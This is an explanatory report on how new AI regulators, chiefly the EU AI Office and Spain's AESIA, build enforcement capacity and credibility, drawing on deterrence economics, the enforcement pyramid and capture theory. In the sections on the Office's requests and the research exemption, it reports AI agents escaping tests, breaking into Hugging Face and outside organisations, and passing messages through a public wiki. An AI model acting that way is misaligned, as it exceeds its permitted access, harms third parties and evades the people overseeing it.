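# How New AI Regulators Build the Capacity and Credibility to Enforce

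## What a supervisory agency needs in order to enforce

A supervisory agency is a public body that checks whether companies obey a set of rules and can act against those that do not. Banks, drug makers and broadcasters have answered to such agencies for decades, but companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are only now coming under such supervision. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Market surveillance authorities enforce the EU's AI Act on AI systems within each member state, and Spain created a new agency for the job. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to punish anybody. Data protection authorities, the national bodies that enforce privacy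 law, have also taken action on AI, as Italy's did with ChatGPT. The first years of these bodies matter because companies are deciding now how much to spend on obeying the new rules, and they have little to judge an agency by except its first cases.

### Capacity and credibility

Enforcement capacity consists of the legal powers, money, staff, technical access and procedures that an agency needs to find and prove a breach. Legislators can grant the powers in a single act, but the rest takes longer. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff at that point, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday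 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

An agency's budget determines how many cases it can run at once and whether it can afford to lose one. Litigation is expensive and takes staff away from inspections. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite write that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes readily will spend more time in court than in mines, which is one of their main arguments for trying persuasion first. An agency also needs enough staff. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls for at least 160 people to work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Those staff need expertise, which outsiders tend to take on trust. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), the political scientist Marver Bernstein complained that everybody credited regulatory commissions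 with expertise but nobody had tested whether they had it, and he found the whole field short of empirical work.

Technical access means being able to examine what the rules cover. An AI supervisor may have to run the model, where a bank supervisor would read ledgers. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted rules that provide for access through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send queries to one another (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). The same regulation covers procedure, the steps by which officials open a case, hear the company and reach a decision that a judge will uphold. Each part of capacity depends on the others. An agency needs engineers to make use of its right to inspect a model, and their work achieves little if the agency's lawyers miss a deadline.

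Credibility is the belief among regulated companies that the agency will find a breach and penalise it. Capacity contributes to that belief but does not alone determine it. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the US Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of their 1977 peak, but in 1984 were 30% above the 1977 level. The statute did not change during this period, so a polluter who looked only at the agency's legal powers would have misjudged the agency in both years.

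Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These percentages are one official's impressions from wartime price control, and it would be rash to apply them to AI. But it is plausible that most firms decide whether to comply by watching what happens to those that cheat.

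### When compliance pays

Economists put the matter in one line. A company complies when

C < p × F

where C is its cost of compliance, p the probability of a penalty and F the size of that penalty.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. If it puts the probability of that fine at 5%, its expected penalty is €15 million, and a compliance programme that costs €12 million is worth paying for.

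Now suppose that investigation and appeals delay payment by five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, €15 million in five years is worth 15 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about €9.3 million, today. The €12 million programme is then no longer worth its cost, even though the law, the fine and the odds are the same. In this example, any delay longer than about two years and four months is enough to change the decision.

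An agency cannot raise the legal maximum, but it has some control over p and over the delay. A p of 5% might come from a 20% chance that the agency notices the breach, a 50% chance that it can then prove it, and a 50% chance that the fine survives in court. If better staff or better access doubled the chance of noticing, p would rise to 10%. The expected penalty would then be about €18.6 million, even after five years of discounting, and the company would comply again.

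The condition has weaknesses. The 3% is a maximum, and if the company expected a fine of half that, its expected penalty would be €7.5 million and it would not comply even if payment were immediate. Conversely, a company may comply even when the condition isn't met because it fears something else more than the fine, such as an order to take its model off the market. Credibility matters so much because p is the company's own guess.

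A deeper objection is that managers do not always reason this way. Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed executives and sat in on inspections in several industries. They saw profit-making nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about the residents. Executives whose companies had been through a scandal cared about their reputation for its own sake. I take this evidence seriously, but nursing homes differ greatly from companies whose rivals may gain by moving faster. The formula is still the best guide to the companies an agency has most reason to worry about, which are those that do make the calculation.

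### The enforcement pyramid

A penalty can be too severe to use. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that some regulators have only one effective sanction, such as taking a television station off the air, and that politicians and the public will accept it only for the most extraordinary offences. The station knows this, so the threat has little effect and the law regulates very little despite its severity.

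Their remedy is the enforcement pyramid, which starts with dialogue and escalates to penalties only when a company does not cooperate. In their example, the inspector first tries persuasion. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Most enforcement happens at the base of the pyramid, through persuasion. The agency must also be ready to return to dialogue when the company starts to cooperate. Game theorists call this tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already made the case for it by modelling enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain in the short run by cheating but both do best over time if they cooperate.

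The pyramid also discourages delay. Even a company that would gain by complying may gain more by stalling, since negotiation postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. Heavier penalties and more frequent inspections for companies that stall remove that advantage.

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe an agency's harshest sanction is, the less often the agency will need it. Their evidence is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky identified a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and from outside, an agency whose threat works looks much like one that is afraid to act. The strategy of starting with cooperation and escalating to sanctions also assumes that regulator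 and company will meet again, since a firm that expects a single encounter has good reason to exploit the initial leniency. AI supervision is promising in this respect because a small number of large model makers will deal with the same officials year after year. The AI Office has so far started with cooperation. A lawyer who represents model providers calls its approach before August 2026 "very cooperative", and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets these requests as the end of the grace period.

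### Reputation

Judges, legislators, journalists and the public form views of an agency, as companies do. *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bases its account of regulatory power on those views. Carpenter divides reputation into four kinds, which *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, presents as questions. Technical reputation concerns whether the agency has the know-how and methods to get a decision right, and performative reputation concerns whether it did get it right. Moral reputation concerns whether the agency shows compassion for the people affected and is free from improper influence. Legal-procedural reputation concerns whether officials followed the accepted procedures.

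Carpenter argues that a good reputation supports several kinds of power, from giving companies orders to shaping the concepts that others use. FDA rules, for example, did much to shape how drug researchers now talk about the phases of a clinical trial.

The four kinds of reputation can conflict. An agency that fines a famous company within months may impress the public but then lose in court because it did not give the company a proper hearing. If it spends four years building a case that will hold up in court, newspapers may well conclude that it is doing nothing. This conflict is harder for a new agency, which has no past successes to offset a failure. The FDA comparison calls for some caution, though, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied, while the AI Office has no power to approve general-purpose models before release.

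### Capture

Capture occurs when a regulator steadily comes to favour the interests of the industry it supervises over the public interest. The pyramid raises this risk because it favours dialogue. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the conditions that let cooperation grow also let capture and corruption grow. They would give citizens' associations a place in the process as a check.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view, until it became "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) developed this idea into a theory that agencies have a life cycle. In that theory, public anger over some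 abuse leads, after a long delay, to a statute. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the industry has better lawyers. As public interest fades, the mature agency settles into routine and tries to avoid conflict with the companies it deals with every day, and in old age it mainly protects them.

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, because they can offer politicians votes and money and because rules keep competitors out. His explanation does not depend on an agency's age. His main examples were weight limits for trucks and occupational licences. He held that one should infer a law's real purpose from who gains by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this method is flawed because every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search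 for winners always succeeds.

Neither theory fits the data very well. Weingast (1978) compared the budgets Congress gave several agencies with the budgets that rival models of regulation predict. The results were tentative, but they showed that groups other than producers had influence, which contradicts both the life-cycle theory and the idea that agencies are designed as cartels from the start.

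*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a much stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards industry, and show that industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. By this standard, Olney's letter proves only that one interested observer made a prediction. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US airline regulator and probably the best American candidate, does not fully meet the test. Carpenter and Moss accept that the test may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are more common.

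Two of their distinctions are useful for AI. Capture comes in degrees, and under weak capture the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Capture can also be corrosive, meaning that companies get the rules or their enforcement weakened, rather than using the rules to shut out rivals. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. The postponement looks corrosive because it gave companies more time, but that gain is not evidence that they caused it, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the same package of amendments widened the AI Office's supervisory role. Carpenter has suggested, in an article for ProMarket, that one way to identify the public interest is to read it from statutes that elected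 bodies have passed and courts have upheld. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but not when, as in this case, the suspicion is that industry shaped the statute.

Groups outside industry may also put pressure on a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other special interests could try to sway a central AI regulator. Carpenter and Moss also allow that a labour union could capture an agency.

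An agency can also be captured without a bribe or a job offer. If it relies on the companies it supervises for information, it may come to see problems as they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and finds all three in AI. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" in 2010 for a related problem, in which interested parties gain control of a rule by burying officials in more material than they can process.

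An incident in July 2026 illustrated the shortage. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is dependence rather than regulatory capture, since nothing in the incident shows a company steering policy, but it leaves room for capture. Officials can reduce the dependence by finding other sources. Ayres and Braithwaite note that nursing-home inspectors rarely finished a visit without a tip from a staff member, and the AI Office now has a channel for whistleblowers.

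### What to ask about each agency

These ideas lead to four questions that apply equally to a privacy regulator in Dublin and a securities regulator in Washington. The first is whom the agency hired, which covers both its expertise and the movement of staff between regulators and companies, whose effects researchers have tried to measure. The second is what its first case was and whether the decision held up in court, since companies will have based their estimate of p largely on that. The third is who funds the agency and whether the funder can cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. The fourth is which companies, experts or citizens' groups its officials meet, and whose account of the technology they rely on when they cannot check it themselves.

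## The EU AI Office and its first enforcement steps

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office inside its own administration in 2024, and the Office has no separate legal existence. Its staff are Commission staff on Commission pay scales, and the powers it uses belong to the Commission. The Commission must take any decision to fine a model maker, and its members also worry about trade, industrial policy and relations with Washington. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of the governments that fund them, but it sets no such requirement for the AI Office.

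The arrangement lets the Office call on Commission lawyers, who have spent decades defending decisions against very large companies in competition cases. It also lets the Office deal with each model maker on behalf of the whole EU. Lawfare contrasts this with privacy law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some lack the resources for it.

The Office both promotes and polices AI, and an official who wants European firms to adopt AI quickly may well hesitate to take a popular model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, will support its work on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models. When the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil-society groups, met in November 2026,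 officials briefed it on both enforcement and innovation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The powers in order

The Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

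Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. The European Commission's summary of the provision, *Article 91*, notes that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information", and a company that ignores one does not immediately face a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can then send a new request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine.

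Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's answers to its requests are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request API access and source code, and can fine a company that refuses. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards.

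Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. EU competition officials have long closed cases this way, without formally finding that the company broke the law.

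Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The percentage is lower than in the GDPR (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%), the EU's law on online platforms, but Lawfare puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling for these offences, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the lower figures come from Article 99, which concerns AI systems and not models.

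The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase any of these fines. The Commission adopted its implementing regulation on procedure only 13 days before the powers began. Officials are therefore learning the procedure on their first cases, and a procedural mistake would give a company grounds for appeal.

### Staffing since 2024

When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it said more than 140 people would work there. It seems to have taken about two years to reach that number. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a staff count from autumn 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the figures that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament in mid-2026. Stan gives the last count before enforcement began.

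| When | Whole Office | Safety specialists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 (planned) | no figure | Commission announcement |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | no figure | 36 in the evaluation unit | Stan |

In autumn 2025 the Office said it would recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's later figure suggests that recruitment fell short or that people left almost as fast as others arrived. The counts of 36 and "over 40" may differ because the evaluation unit is the safety unit under another name, counted at another date, or because it is the part of that unit that tests models. On either count, roughly a quarter of the Office worked on the safety of advanced models when its powers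 took effect. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, where the first serious incidents occurred.

The Office has hired some well-qualified people. Jan Brauner came to the safety unit from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. These cases are too few to show much about how staff move between the Office and other employers.

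Hiring has been slow, partly because of pay. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These are good salaries in most professions, but leading AI companies pay technical staff several times as much. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to compete. Recruitment also takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

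Commission staff must be EU citizens, so the Office cannot hire most of the world's specialists. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth thought this was an unwritten political wish and not a rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that few AI experts have European nationality, and that many of them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

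These explanations come from interviews, and nobody has measured how much each obstacle matters. But the post of Lead Scientific Adviser shows how long a single appointment can take. Applications closed in December 2024, the post was still vacant in autumn 2025, and the Commission reported Abate's appointment only when enforcement began in August 2026.

Several people have proposed larger numbers. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain proposed 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, whereas the Office had hoped to employ 160 people in total by the end of 2025. These proposals look reasonable given the workload. In its first month of enforcement the Office sent questions to more than 30 companies, nearly one for every safety specialist. The same people must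 also read the answers, test models and prepare decisions that will stand up in court.

### The Scientific Panel and other borrowed expertise

The Act gives the Office access to experts it cannot hire. It created a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which first met in mid-2026. Panel members can help with evaluations under Article 92. The Panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to examine a model. Panel members keep their own careers, so the Commission's pay scales matter less to them than to its employees.

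Virkkunen met the Panel in early October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The warning is useful, but outside experts know little beyond what the laboratories publish. To learn about unreported incidents, officials need access that only the Commission's formal powers can compel.

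The Office has other help. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, Cornelißen notes. In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, with the aim of having it in operation by 2027. Lawfare believes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's staff. If so, the EU will compete with the laboratories for evaluators as well as for employees.

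### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The Office needed the Act's rules on models spelled out before it could enforce them. The Act left this to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and campaign groups took part. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

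Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model makers had privileged access. The companies attended their own workshops with the experts drafting the Code, while most other participants could only submit written comments and ask questions in large online meetings. The Commission had announced these workshops at the outset. It justified them by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to model makers, and it promised to share the minutes with everyone else.

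The access is not in dispute, but access alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires a shift in policy that industry plausibly caused. Policy arguably did shift in the third draft, of March 2025, which moved several risks to fundamental rights from the list that companies had to assess to a list that they might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. It is much harder to show that the workshops caused the change, because the drafters also had to stay within what the Act requires. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. The final text expects outside evaluators to examine the most advanced models in many cases, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

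The complaint still matters because model makers had a special part in shaping the Code, and signing it now brings gentler supervision. Lawfare reports that the Commission promised signatories increased trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. Gentler supervision is a reasonable way to encourage cooperation as long as the Office checks whether signatories do what they promised.

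### From dialogue to the first formal requests

From August 2025 the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explain to officials how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It adds that in one important way nothing would change in August 2026. Starting with dialogue puts the Office at the base of the enforcement pyramid, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend.

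In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming in the dialogues but that larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were also reluctant to provide the summary of training data, which the Act had required since August 2025. Companies knew that the Commission could not yet fine them, so the large ones lost little by waiting.

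Accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler gives 24 August 2026, and Virkkunen told Euractiv about them on 26 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Star, dates the Commission's announcement to 1 September. These accounts are compatible if the letters went out on the 24th, Virkkunen disclosed them on the 26th and the Commission's spokesman discussed them at length the following week.

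Reports differ slightly on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reports that copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. A Commission spokesman told the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions on safety, security and training. Mätzler adds that makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The simplest reading is that the Office wrote to somewhat more than 30 companies, asked most of them about copyright and transparency, and asked a smaller group of them about safety.

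The Office sent copyright questions to companies that had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal inquiries. Its safety questions covered how a company protects its model from theft, how much access it gives outside evaluators and how it monitors use after release. Shortly before, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had predicted that the Office was likely to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. It did, but the missing summaries were easier to pursue because an official can confirm without any testing that a company has not published a document, which suits an agency with few engineers.

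The Office did not write to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had already had a very close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. This makes sense as a reward for cooperation, and it matches what the Commission had promised signatories of the Code. But the two companies whose models had caused the most serious incidents of the summer may therefore have received no formal request at first. The Commission would not say whether they had.

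### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic said in July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. More cases involving OpenAI came to light in September. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about this.

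Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because companies must report incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites a press account that OpenAI's leaders had known of the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. On 11 September Regnier told both companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Those powers are at the top of the pyramid, while the Office was still near the bottom. Such a reminder takes little effort and may be effective, but only as long as companies think the Commission would use these powers.

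Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The date of the requests is again uncertain. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carries an interview, published on 12 October, in which Virkkunen named the two companies and mentioned several Chinese firms as further recipients. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) places the requests in October. Early October fits both accounts and would explain why the Commission had been so vague in September. Virkkunen also said in the interview that companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing, but that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not sell it.

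The answers evidently left gaps, and by 10 November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reports that officials asked how often the incidents occurred, how far they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk management. Officials were also looking into reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers.

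If the report is right, the Office will have moved from voluntary documents to formal proceedings in about five months. It followed the order the pyramid prescribes, taking each step because the one before had failed. The Office has not yet tested any model under Article 92. Its questions concern what the companies did, and the companies supplied nearly all of the evidence. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for capacity to verify such claims. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

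### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

A court may still decide that the Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and both companies were testing when the incidents happened. Euronews presented the dispute as a first test of the rules in its headline, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

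Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thinks legislators never imagined agents that escape during a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent got out. There is also a policy argument for this reading, which is that laboratories need to run risky tests, including tests of how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm, and will run fewer of them if an accident can turn an exempt experiment into a regulated product.

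A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The argument is persuasive as a case for what the law should cover but less convincing as a reading of the current law, because the exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market and does not mention the effects of an accident.

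The Commission's better argument, which Bloomberg's sources mention, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires makers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also take the view that a model's life cycle, and with it these duties, starts with the main training run. Lawyers for the companies can reply that the exemption limits the scope of the whole Act, including Article 55, and that guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

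The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This exclusion does not seem to cover these breaches, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the breaches.

Much may depend on whether OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol, its flagship model, in Europe when it ran the test. Stan reports that Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the incidents occurred before the models were on the EU market. If a version of Sol was already on sale there, the exemption would be much harder to invoke, although lawyers could then argue over whether the tested version was the same model. The Commission can use an Article 91 request to find this out. It could also avoid the dispute that way, since it can fine a company for a misleading answer whatever the status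 of the original test.

The Commission takes a risk whether or not it opens a case. If it does and the Court finds that the exemption applies, every laboratory will know that its internal tests are exempt, and the Office's legal reputation will suffer in its first year of enforcement. If it does not, the laboratories will probably conclude the same without a judgment.

### The Digital Services Act as a yardstick

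The Commission has already enforced a comparable law, the Digital Services Act, whose duties applied to the largest online platforms from late August 2023. That October the Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a request for information. It opened formal proceedings on 18 December and published preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under that law, for misleading users with paid check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and denying researchers access to data.

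The AI Office has moved at roughly the same pace as the X case. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers, whereas X received its first request after about seven weeks. Formal proceedings in December or January would come four or five months after the powers began, compared with a little under four months for X. The model makers also had an extra year to prepare, since their duties applied from August 2025.

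If the AI cases then took as long as the one against X, the first fine would come around December 2028, about two years and five months after the incidents of July 2026. That delay is just long enough that the company in the example of the €12 million compliance programme would have been better off not complying. An appeal would not necessarily add to the delay, because it does not by itself suspend a Commission fine, although companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying.

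Lawfare argues that the early proceedings under the Digital Services Act made platforms take their duties more seriously long before any fine. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements, and X at least did not change enough to avoid a penalty. Lawfare also points out that the platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition law. The AI Office lacks both advantages, and its first cases depend on a harder question of scope.

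Another case under the same law suggests a quicker route. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the reward scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the same kind of settlement with a model maker. The Commission would gain enforceable changes, for example to how a laboratory isolates its test systems, and would avoid a judgment on the research exemption. But if the commitments were vague, other companies might conclude that they could settle a serious incident with only a promise.

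### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed the EU's approach well before the first requests. In February 2025 Vice-President J.D. Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. After the fine on X, the State Department barred several Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had been responsible for the Digital Services Act.

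The Commission answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to companies of every nationality. Its conduct on general-purpose models has been fairly consistent with that answer. In July 2025, when more than 40 European companies also asked for a two-year pause, a spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. The Commission later proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, but it kept 2 August 2026 as the date when its powers over model makers take effect. The first letters also went to companies in Europe and Asia.

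This does not rule out that the pressure has had an effect. A decision not to open a case leaves no public record, and an official who wants to delay can say that the Commission is still assessing replies. The suspicion is hard to dispel because the Commission, which would impose any fine on OpenAI, also negotiates trade with the US government.

The politics have shifted somewhat since. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent its own demands for documents on safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Washington will find it harder to argue that Brussels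 is singling out American companies while a US agency is investigating the same two.

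## Spain's AI supervisory agency and the other national authorities

The AI Act relies on authorities in each member state to supervise most uses of AI outside the AI Office's remit, from software that ranks job applicants to lift controls. Spain was the first member state to create an agency solely to supervise AI, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), based in A Coruña. AESIA began work in June 2024. It has not announced opening or closing any enforcement case, mainly because its power to fine depends on a law that the government sent to parliament only in May 2026.

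### Building AESIA

Spain's parliament authorised the agency in December 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and the government included it in its plan for spending EU pandemic recovery money. The cabinet approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023 by an urgent procedure. According to the preamble of the decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), Spain wanted the agency in place before the Act's obligations took effect.

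Unlike the AI Office, AESIA is a separate legal body. But it answers to the digital ministry, through the secretariat of state that promotes AI in Spain, and the ministry pays its costs until parliament approves a budget for it. Spain passed no new national budget for 2024 or 2025, so the ministry funded the agency's first years. A funder in that position can respond to an unwelcome decision by delaying approval of new posts, without cutting anything.

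The first employees joined in the summer of 2024 under the agency's first director, Ignasi Belda. In February 2025 they moved into temporary offices lent by the city, and by August there were around 30 of them (AESIA, 2025). That December the digital ministry promised 55 within the next quarter in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025). The agency missed that target. On 30 April 2026 its new director told a committee of the lower house that it had hired almost 40 people and was recruiting 19 more (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Pedreño Molina, an opposition member from the Popular Party, replied that the original design had called for 80.

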